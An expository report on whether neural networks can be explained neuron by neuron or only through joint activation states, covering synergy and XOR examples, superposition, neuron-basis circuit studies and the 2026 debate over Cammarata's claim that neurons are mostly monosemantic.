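# Whether Neural Networks Can Be Explained Unit by Unit or Only Through Their Overall State

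## What it means to explain a network by its parts or by its overall state

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows and usually do not know them. Interpretability researchers try to find these rules, and those in the mechanistic branch do so by studying the computation inside the network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for understanding a network's decision-making: knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

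Most attempts to explain a neural network start by breaking it into parts, but researchers disagree about what the parts should be. Single neurons were the obvious first choice, partly because neuroscience had a "neuron doctrine", which treats the individual nerve cell as the working unit of the brain. But many artificial neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. Some researchers took this as a reason to look for better parts. Others think that some of what a network does is done by many parts jointly, so it can't be described by listing what each part does.

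The two camps are hard to compare because their basic terms are loosely defined. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), there is not yet a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many researchers instead work from three assumptions: activations encode intermediate variables ("features"), successive layers combine these in "circuits", and the circuits carry out algorithms that people can at least partly understand. These assumptions do not specify how many neurons a feature may occupy.

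### The parts of a network and the ways to test them

An artificial neuron holds one number, its activation. In the simplest design, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that the network computes in the same step from the previous step's output.

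The transformer, the design behind current language models, has some further parts. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between tokens: a head works out how much each position should draw on the others and adds the resulting mixture to the stream. Blocks of ordinary neurons, known as multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, then process each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity):

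$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the tokens, and every later term is what one block adds to the stream. Explaining a transformer piece by piece is appealing in large part because each component's contribution is a separate term in this sum. But the terms are not independent, because each block computes its contribution from a stream that already contains the contributions of all earlier blocks.

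In this report, a *unit* is a part defined by the network's architecture, such as a neuron or an attention head. The *activation state* is the list of numbers that a layer, or the whole network, holds while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, the activation state changes from one input to the next.

A *direction* is a weighted sum of neuron activations (α times the first neuron's activation, plus β times the second's, and so on), treated as one axis of the space of possible activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that α and β are not part of the network's own computation. A researcher has to find them with an extra tool, such as a classifier trained on the activations. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one task. A well-known example is a group of attention heads that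 picks the right name to come next when a sentence has mentioned two people.

Two kinds of experiment test such claims. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and the experimenter records what happens to the output. An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the state on one input with the value that the same part had on another input. Suppose a part encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Then copying its value from a plural sentence into a singular one should change the form of the verb and leave the rest alone. Mueller and colleagues express the result of either experiment as an indirect effect,

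$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where *m* is some measure of the output on input *x*, $z_1$ is the value that the part *z* takes by itself, and $z_2$ is the value that the experimenter forces on it.

### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

In explainable AI, the field that tries to justify machine-learning systems' decisions to people, a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) defines local explanation precisely, using the relevance of a few attributes to the model's decision on one case. If the case is a loan applicant and the only attribute considered is income, its relevance is the probability that the model gives the same decision to a random applicant with the same income. If that probability is high, income explains the decision locally.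 A global explanation has to hold for applicants in general. Sharkey and colleagues likewise distinguish local attribution methods, which explain why a model made a particular decision, from "global" explanations of how it solves a whole class of problems.

Here, a fact is *local* if it concerns one part of the network and *non-local* if it concerns several parts jointly. This distinction is independent of the one between local and global in explainable AI. If one neuron detects dog snouts in every image, that is a global fact in the explainable-AI sense but a local one here. An account of a single answer that involves thousands of interacting neurons is local in the explainable-AI sense but non-local here.

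The literature mixes these two senses of "local" and "global" often enough to cause confusion. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) faults analysis of single units for missing "global properties or interdependencies between units", and in the same sentence describes other methods as covering the behaviour around one sample. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) uses "nonlocality" in another sense, as a score for how widely a learned feature's influences spread over the tokens of a text. The score is just under 1 bit for a feature that responds to people named Robert and about 4.5 bits for one that responds to phrases about selecting suitable products. Whatever their scores, both features could be single directions, and so local in the sense used here.

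### Properties of the activation state

Here, a property is a function that takes the activation state, a list of numbers, and returns an answer, such as yes or no, or a quantity. "Neuron 12 is above 0.5" and "more than half of the neurons in this layer are active" are both properties. To ask whether a property is local, one must first specify a decomposition, meaning a way of dividing the state into parts, and what counts as reading the property off a part. Usually the criterion is a threshold, so the property holds when some number is large enough.

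Properties then form a ladder, according to how much of the state they involve.

1. One neuron. The property holds when that neuron's activation is high. Mueller and colleagues cite neurons in an image-generating network that are responsible for objects such as trees or windows, a role that researchers confirmed by switching those neurons off and on.
2. One direction. The property holds when a weighted sum of neurons is high, and every neuron in the layer may contribute a little. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction need not be the only way, or the whole of the way, in which the model represents refusal.
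3. A subspace, which is several directions taken together. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates.
4. A non-linear function of many units, such as a comparison or a product, which no single weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce.
5. A property spread over several layers, or over successive forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network, and a language model needs one for each token it writes. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the production of one specific token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens is still hard to summarise.

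The units of explanation up to the subspace are nested, since a neuron is a direction with only one nonzero coefficient and a direction is a one-dimensional subspace. A researcher who moves to a more general unit therefore keeps every description the narrower ones allowed, but has more candidates to search. A researcher can test every neuron in a layer one at a time, but a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ sets of neurons, about 10³⁰ for a hundred neurons, and infinitely many possible directions.

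### Two units that differ

The simplest non-local property takes two units. Let each be on or off with equal probability, independently of the other, and let the property be "they differ". There are four equally likely states, and the units differ in two of them. Someone who knows nothing about the state therefore faces an even chance, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. Now tell them that the first unit is on. The second is still on or off with equal probability, so the chance that the two differ is still even, and they have learned 0 bits. The same goes for the second unit alone. Tell them both values and the answer is certain:

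$$I(X_1 : Y) = I(X_2 : Y) = 0 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(X_1 X_2 : Y) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Griffith and Koch, in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), use this case, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two variables, as their standard example of *synergistic* information, which the whole carries but no single member does. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) uses the same example to argue for sorting information by part and whole, since several sources together can provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone.

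If the second unit is a copy of the first and the property is "the first is on", each unit carries the full bit and the pair carries no more, because the information is duplicated. If the units are independent again and the property is "both are on", each alone carries about 0.31 bits and the pair about 0.81. As with "they differ", the pair carries more than the sum of its parts, but "both are on" can be restated as two separate facts, that the first is on and that the second is on. "They differ" can't be restated this way, because whether it helps for the first unit to be on depends entirely on the second.

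That dependence also makes experiments on single units misleading. Suppose a network computes "they differ" correctly and an experimenter ablates the second unit by holding it at zero. The output then follows the first unit and is right in half of the cases, no better than guessing. Ablating the first unit does the same damage. Ablation therefore makes each unit look indispensable, even though observing either one alone makes it look irrelevant. Forcing the second unit from off to on changes the output from "same" to "differ" when the first unit is off, and from "differ" to "same" when it is on, so the signed effects cancel exactly when averaged. An experimenter who looked only at the average indirect effect would conclude that the unit does nothing.

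The example extends to any number of units if the property is "an odd number of units are on". With twenty independent units, any nineteen carry 0 bits of information about the property, and all twenty together carry 1 bit.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that in real language models, components in the middle layers show synergy, meaning they jointly carry information beyond what the individual parts carry, while early and late layers hold more redundant information. It also reports that removing the synergistic components does disproportionate harm to performance. The measurement is much coarser than the arithmetic above. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the method, in which researchers reduce each attention head's output on each token to its overall size and compute synergy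 for one pair of heads at a time, because a full decomposition over all the heads is intractable. This method could miss a dependence among three heads that no two of them show, or anything that a head expresses by the direction of its output rather than its size. The results make it plausible that joint information matters in these models, but they concern attention heads, which are only one way of dividing a network.

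### Why locality depends on the decomposition

Take two neurons with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let the property be that 0.6$a_1$ + 0.8$a_2$ is greater than 1. Neither neuron settles this by itself, so among neurons the property is non-local. Now describe the same state with two new coordinates:

$$u = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2, \qquad v = -0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2$$

This is a rotation of the axes. It loses no information, since $a_1$ = 0.6*u* − 0.8*v* and $a_2$ = 0.8*u* + 0.6*v*. In the new coordinates the property is "*u* is greater than 1", which doesn't depend on *v*. A non-local property has become local, though nothing in the network has changed. The rotation can also make a local property non-local. "The first neuron is above 1" was local before, and now it depends on both *u* and *v*.

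Only some parts of a network have a special set of axes. Inside an MLP block, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons form such a set, which Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis. The residual stream contains no such operation. If one rotated it and adjusted the components that read from it and write to it, the network would compute the same thing. A description of the residual stream number by number therefore relies on coordinates that have no special role in the computation.

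Failure to find a property in any single neuron is weak evidence that the property belongs to the whole state, because the researcher may have picked the wrong axes. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers must first choose what to analyse in a network, and that single neurons will reveal little if the information lies in subspaces that do not line up with them. One reason to expect this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Interchange interventions can be adapted to test for information stored along other axes. In the distributed version that Geiger and colleagues describe in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the experimenter changes the coordinates, swaps a value in the new ones, and changes back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable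 Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses this method to test whether a variable of a simple algorithm corresponds to something spread over many neurons.

"They differ" turns out to be instructive here as well. Add the two on/off units together. The sum is 0, 1 or 2, and the units differ exactly when it is 1. So a single direction carries the whole bit that neither unit carried, and the synergy has vanished with a change of axes. The catch is in how one reads the direction. "Exactly 1, neither 0 nor 2" is not a threshold, and with thresholds alone no direction will do. Suppose that weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a threshold *t* did the job. With both units off the sum is 0 and must not pass, so *t* is at least 0. With one unit on it must pass, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ each exceed *t*, and their total exceeds 2*t*. But with both on the sum must not pass, so the same total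 is at most *t*. Both cannot be true. (Reversing the inequality does not help, since that only flips the signs.)

A claim that a property is non-local is incomplete unless it specifies what counts as a part and which ways of reading the parts are allowed. The more freedom researchers have in choosing either, the more properties will count as local.

Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* classifies properties of geometrical figures by the computation needed to recognise them. Convexity, which looks like a property of the whole figure, can be recognised by applying one threshold to the sum of many small checks. Each check uses only three points, testing whether the midpoint of two points in the figure falls outside it. The order of a property is the smallest *k* for which checks that each use at most *k* points are enough to recognise it. For two points, "both are on" has order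 1 and "they differ" has order 2. Non-locality in this sense comes in degrees, and a property can involve every part of a system even when each interaction behind it involves only a few parts.

### What "requires" can mean

Someone who says that explaining a network requires reference to its overall state may mean one of three things.

A network's input and weights determine every activation, and the activations determine the output. For a language model, the output is a set of probabilities for the next token, and only the random draw among them is left undetermined. Mueller and colleagues accordingly treat the full graph of a network's computation as a complete causal graph from input to output. Those who say a network can be explained only through its overall state are therefore wrong if they mean that no account in terms of units exists. Even the odd-number property has such an account,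 since a table with one row for each combination of unit values gives the right answer every time.

People who say a network can't be explained unit by unit may mean that no *short* account in terms of units exists, which is a much better claim than that none exists at all. A single prediction can involve millions of operations, as Molnar notes in *Neural Network Interpretation*, and no person could follow them all. Olah and colleagues ran into this problem when they built visual displays of an image classifier for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). Showing every neuron would have given a complete account, but there were tens of thousands of them, and even the hundreds of channels (sets of neurons that run the same detector at different places in the image) could overwhelm a viewer. When the output depends on units jointly, the account grows quickly with the number of units.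 According to *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, *k* attributes with *c* values each can form *c* to the power *k* configurations, so a table for twenty on/off units has 1,048,576 rows. If the output depends only on whether an odd number of those units are on, the five words "an odd number are on" can replace the whole table.

However, only someone who already has the concept of an odd number can use those five words, and there is also a brief unit-by-unit recipe, which is to go through the units in order and flip a switch at each one that is on. Whether a short account exists depends on which vocabulary we allow and how much error we accept. Anyone who claims that a short account must refer to the whole state has to show that no reasonable choice of parts works as well.

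Or they may mean that an account in terms of units misses what holds *across cases*. Two networks might both compute "they differ", one with its third and seventeenth neurons and the other with its fifth and fortieth. Correct lists of what each network's neurons do would have no entries in common, and neither list would include the rule that the networks share. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to real cases like this. A circuit's algorithm can remain fairly consistent over training and across model sizes while the specific components that implement it change. When one method for extracting features is run repeatedly, individual features may be unstable while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. This is decent evidence against tying an explanation to particular neurons. It is much weaker evidence that an explanation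 must refer to the network's overall state, because a circuit or a subspace may still be a small part of the network.

A short explanation can also fail to generalize. Olah and colleagues made their displays manageable by merging neurons into a few groups, but they computed the groups separately for each image, so the groups for one image did not carry over to another.

The serious dispute is over these last two claims, whether descriptions by parts can be short enough to use and whether they capture what stays the same from case to case. Both questions are partly empirical, and the answers may differ between behaviours. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of neuron, feature, circuit or population as a hypothesis that researchers should test against the neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the computation also persists in the wider population,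 and one who finds a population pattern should check whether a few neurons or a circuit would have been enough.

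## The view that single neurons are enough

The most direct way to explain a network by its parts is to treat its neurons as those parts. On this view, researchers can understand the whole network by studying its neurons one at a time and following the connections between them. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues argued for this approach in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay about InceptionV1, Google's image classifier from 2014. They found neurons that seemed to build on one another. Curve detectors fed into a circle detector, and detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues fed into a dog-head detector. The curve detectors were the clearest case of neurons with a single function. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the same line of work, reports that they have no meaningful second function. They respond weakly to edges and angles, but that follows from how the network detects curves.

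Other neurons in InceptionV1 were harder to interpret. The best known, 4e:55, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), such polysemantic neurons blocked attempts to trace circuits neuron by neuron, and researchers suspected that superposition caused the polysemanticity.

The results for language models looked even worse. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project that used one language model to label the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. In this kind of labelling, a model reads passages on which a neuron fired and proposes a description, and an automatic procedure scores how well it fits. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about 5,200. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box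 Assumptions* (2026) adds that this figure came from the project's most generous measure.

### How few neurons a task needs

If neurons were poor units for explaining a network, we would expect a simple task to involve thousands of them, but far fewer units from a better set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons. They compared its neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

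The main task was subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is", and given "The athlete that the managers", it should score "like" higher than "likes". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number. The measure *m* is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 others for testing it.

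To find the circuit, they gave every neuron *v* an attribution score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here Δ*v* is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair, and the derivative measures how much *m* changes when the activation rises slightly. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the plural sentence and 0.5 on the singular one, and *m* rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, its score is 0.45. A neuron that has the same activation on both sentences scores zero.

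The derivative is the weak point, because in a deep non-linear network the slope at one point can poorly predict the effect of a larger change. The common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes for this, while a different method, RelP, needed one. RelP computes the slope in a replacement model, where the non-linear operations act as fixed multipliers with the values they took on that input. It also halves the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied, so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues used the replacement model only to rank the neurons, and ran all tests of the resulting circuits on the original network.

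They then kept the *k* highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activations, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

using averages over the test sentences, where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference for the right verb. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else, and here the ideal value is 0.

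About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both tests, making them roughly as compact a set as the SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured neurons in the wrong place, using what an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, where the neurons form a privileged basis. This change alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and switching to RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs. They report that the findings also hold without paired sentences, with each neuron scored against a baseline of zero.

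This is good evidence that neurons allow a compact description of how the model does this task. It's weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could belong to this circuit and also to dozens of unrelated ones. A neuron is also counted once for each position in the sentence where it appears, so there may be fewer than 200 distinct neurons. Subject-verb agreement is also one of the simplest language tasks.

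Naming the capital of the state that contains a given city is a harder task, and it depends more directly on meaning. A model can do it by first working out the state. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that encode such intermediate steps, and they could change the model's answer by steering those neurons. Other researchers had earlier found these steps by training a substitute for the MLP blocks. Working with the neurons themselves requires no additional training and leaves no reconstruction error, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret. This is perhaps the strongest argument for neurons, and it doesn't depend on how many of them are easy to label. However, the explanation refers to sets of neurons, so it supports the single-neuron view only if researchers can say what each neuron contributes.

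### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026. He now thinks that he and other researchers misread the standard examples of polysemanticity. After looking again at the images that activate neuron 4e:55, he concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

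The V-shape reading does more than rename the known examples, because it also applies to images of other things. According to Hindustan Times and Head Topics, the neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, does not fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and is inhibited by round shapes. The label "cats and cars" would not have led anyone to expect a response to pool tables. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose or shape shared by several kinds of object. Head Topics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that 4e:55 does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common, a more modest claim than saying it was never a cat-and-car neuron.

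For the harder cases he proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that starts by detecting one pattern develops responses to others derived from it during training. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture, but each step is easy to follow. The neuron's meanings are related, at least in that each developed from an earlier one, whereas under superposition a network groups unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time, so a researcher learns almost nothing from the grouping. The claim can be tested because it is partly about the order in which the responses developed. Saved copies of the network from earlier in training should show the "iy" response before the "do it yourself" one.

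Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another of Cammarata's cases on his blog, thezvi. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too, although the neuron had at first looked like the arbitrary mixture he expected to find eventually.

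He also explains why almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. He blames the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. He reports that with later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this is right, it is evidence against superposition as a general consequence of having too few neurons, since the improved network has no more of them. But it also means that the tools were only part of the problem in the original network, so a researcher who has to explain a badly designed network can't assume that its neurons are easy to interpret.

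### What the audits counted

Cammarata's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, and they refer to neuron *poles*. The reason lies in how neurons in models such as Qwen and Llama work. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot u$$

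SiLU(*g*) is close to zero when *g* is strongly negative and close to *g* when *g* is large and positive. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron is active, while *u* determines the sign of *a*. The neuron adds *a* times a fixed output vector *w* to the residual stream, which pushes the stream along *w* when *a* is positive and in the opposite direction when *a* is negative. The two poles are the positive and negative ends of the range of *a*, and they can have quite different effects.

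The audit classified roughly 90% of poles as having one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata found similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look better. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 90% clean poles would mean that both poles were clean in only 81% of neurons. A neuron with one clear job at its positive end and an unrelated clear job at its negative end would also count as two successes, although it would be plainly polysemantic under the older way of counting. Counting poles is still defensible, because anyone can read the sign and the two ends never act at the same moment.

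Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons now seemed to him to have just one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the result depends much more on what counts as one main meaning.

This re-audit helps explain the widely noticed rise from 1.7% to 90%, two figures that Mowshowitz points out are not directly comparable. The 1.7% figure is based on an older model, a count of whole neurons and the automatic labelling of 2023. The 90% figure is based on a newer model, a count of poles, better tools and a judgement about whether a main job exists. On GPT-2 XL alone, the figure still rose from 1.7% to about 70%. Most of the apparent progress must therefore come from the tools and the standard, and cleaner neurons in newer models can explain at most the remaining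 20 points or so.

### How different two meanings have to be

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

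The notation of *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for describing polysemantic neurons, helps to locate the disagreement. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of texts that strongly activate a neuron, and divide it by concept into *K* groups:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{D}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{D}_K\}$$

A neuron with one meaning has *K* = 1. But *K* depends on two choices that the neuron's behavior doesn't determine. One is how strongly a text must activate the neuron to be included in the set. A higher threshold will usually leave fewer groups. (Cammarata's percentages also depend on thresholds, according to Head Topics.) The other is how different two texts must be to count as different concepts. Two people could agree on every measurement of the "iy" neuron and still disagree about *K*. Someone who accepts a shared origin as a link will say 1, while someone who thinks that a pair of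 letters and a phrase about home repairs are different things will say 2.

Cammarata accepts that an observer is involved and uses this in his favor, arguing that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network presumably treats them as similar. That is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to refute. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic essay, unintentionally illustrates the problem with an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which are produced in Italy. With a long enough list of possible links, a determined reader could find one for many random collections.

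The solution is to require descriptions that predict something. Cammarata had promised a technical companion paper, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* appeared on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They sort a neuron's activity into "modes" according to the small circuits in which the neuron takes part. They evaluate written descriptions in several ways, including simulation, which tests whether a description can be used to predict how the neuron will fire. They also compare neurons with random directions, because if a random mixture of neurons were just as easy to describe, the descriptions would owe more to the describer's ingenuity than to anything special about neurons.

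One of the paper's examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". The second mode could be an offshoot of the first, because the words share an ending or because Colorado has tornadoes, but it could also be a coincidence. Whether these count as two meanings matters little, since the paper lists both modes and reports how rare the second is. A reader who distrusts the phrase "one main job" can use the list instead.

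*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) examined language models of different designs on a variety of datasets. It found that even the neurons most strongly tied to a particular concept, where the single-neuron view should do best, were consistently polysemantic, meaning that they responded to more than one concept. But the activations for different concepts tended to fall into separate ranges with little overlap. For example, a neuron's activation might be around one value for one concept and around a higher value for another. If so, an explanation can still refer to a single neuron, but it has to specify which range of activation goes with which concept. It also can't ignore weak activations, which may carry a different meaning from strong ones.

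Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and he says it is highly speculative that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs. As Head Topics notes, the essay has not been peer reviewed. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, has a commercial interest in the answer, so results from outside the company are especially useful.

### What a labelled neuron explains

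Some of these results came from Anthropic's fellowship programme in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and also for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", though the inputs look unrelated. It does this when its activation is negative, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

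A label based only on inputs can therefore leave out the neuron's effect, while one based only on the effect, such as "adds John", leaves out whether the text is about software or scripture. A full description needs both. Cammarata makes a similar point when he suggests thinking of neurons as control flow, in terms of what each one lets through and keeps out. This is a sensible way to think about a gate, but it counts against the idea that each neuron can be explained by itself, because what a gate does depends on what reaches it from elsewhere.

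Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less, which fits well with the claim that neurons are readable in use. But a neuron can add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, so the result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. When a neuron has several meanings, a reader can't tell which one applies from its activation alone and has to consult the rest of the state. Tigges and colleagues present two case studies of how models distinguish such meanings.

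Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see which facts a model would lose, and they usually had to change many neurons before it got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. This result only partly supports the single-neuron view. The labels would help a researcher find which neurons bear on a fact. But the researcher couldn't tell from one neuron's label whether the model would still get the fact right without that neuron, because that depends on whether other neurons can make up for its loss.

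A complete list of labels would give a researcher a place to start on almost any question about the network, and Cammarata expects each solved neuron to make its neighbours easier to solve, as in a crossword. But the labels would describe the parts, not the rule by which they combine. In the odd-number example, every unit could have a perfect label without oddness appearing in any of them, and a researcher would still have to work out the rule from the connections. Nanda worries, more practically, that neurons that look harmless separately could do harm in combination.

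The audits also cover only MLP neurons, not attention heads or the residual stream. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, does not expect neurons to be enough for the whole network. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he describes MLPs as already fairly tractable, and he forecasts one method that finds multi-dimensional subspaces in the residual stream and another that breaks up the attention weights.

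## The view that the right parts are directions or pieces of the weights

A network may still be explainable by its parts even if those parts aren't neurons, because the architecture defines the neurons and training may organise the computation differently. On this view, researchers can give local explanations once they find the right parts, which could be directions in the activation space or pieces of the weights.

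An early argument for looking beyond neurons came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. At the time, researchers usually interpreted a neuron by finding the images that activated it most and asking what these had in common. If φ(*x*) is the list of a layer's activations for image *x*, and $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere, this means looking for

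$$x' = \arg\max_x \langle \varphi(x), e_i \rangle$$

Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction *v*. They tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which classifies photographs. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. For example, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning was in the space of activations rather than in individual units.

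This comparison is weak because people judged the rows of images by eye and may have seen links that mean little. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) made the comparison by measurement, scoring each unit of AlexNet by how well it matched labelled visual concepts. Randomly rotating the axes reduced the scores significantly. So AlexNet's neurons are better parts than random directions, but other directions could be much better than the neurons. Supporting that possibility requires a reason to expect such directions and a method for finding them.

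### Five features in two dimensions

The reason usually given is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, *b* is a constant for each feature, and the column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature *i*. Given five features that were active on most inputs, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

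Some arithmetic shows how this can work. Call the features A, B, C, D and E, in order around a regular pentagon, and give each direction a length of 1. To read a feature, multiply the state by its direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. With each active feature at a value of 1, the readings are:

| Active | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
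| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, the other four readings should be zero, and any nonzero values are called interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and setting *b* to −0.31 removes the rest. This also lowers A's reading to 0.69, which slightly longer directions would correct. When A and B are both active, they are read correctly, at 1.00 each. But when A and C are active, only B's reading is above zero, although B is absent. No other method of reading could fix this, because the directions of A and C add up to 0.62 times the direction of B, so the state with A and C active is identical to the state with B active at 0.62.

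How much this matters depends on how often features are active at the same time. If five features are independent and each is active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs. If each is active on 10% of inputs, this falls to 8%, and if each is active on 1%, to about 0.1%. Once features are rare, halving how often each one occurs roughly halves the benefit of storing it but cuts the overlaps to about a quarter. Storing all the features is therefore worth the occasional error if they are rare enough.

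Elhage and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula for the network's loss, the error that training reduces, in a version without ReLU:

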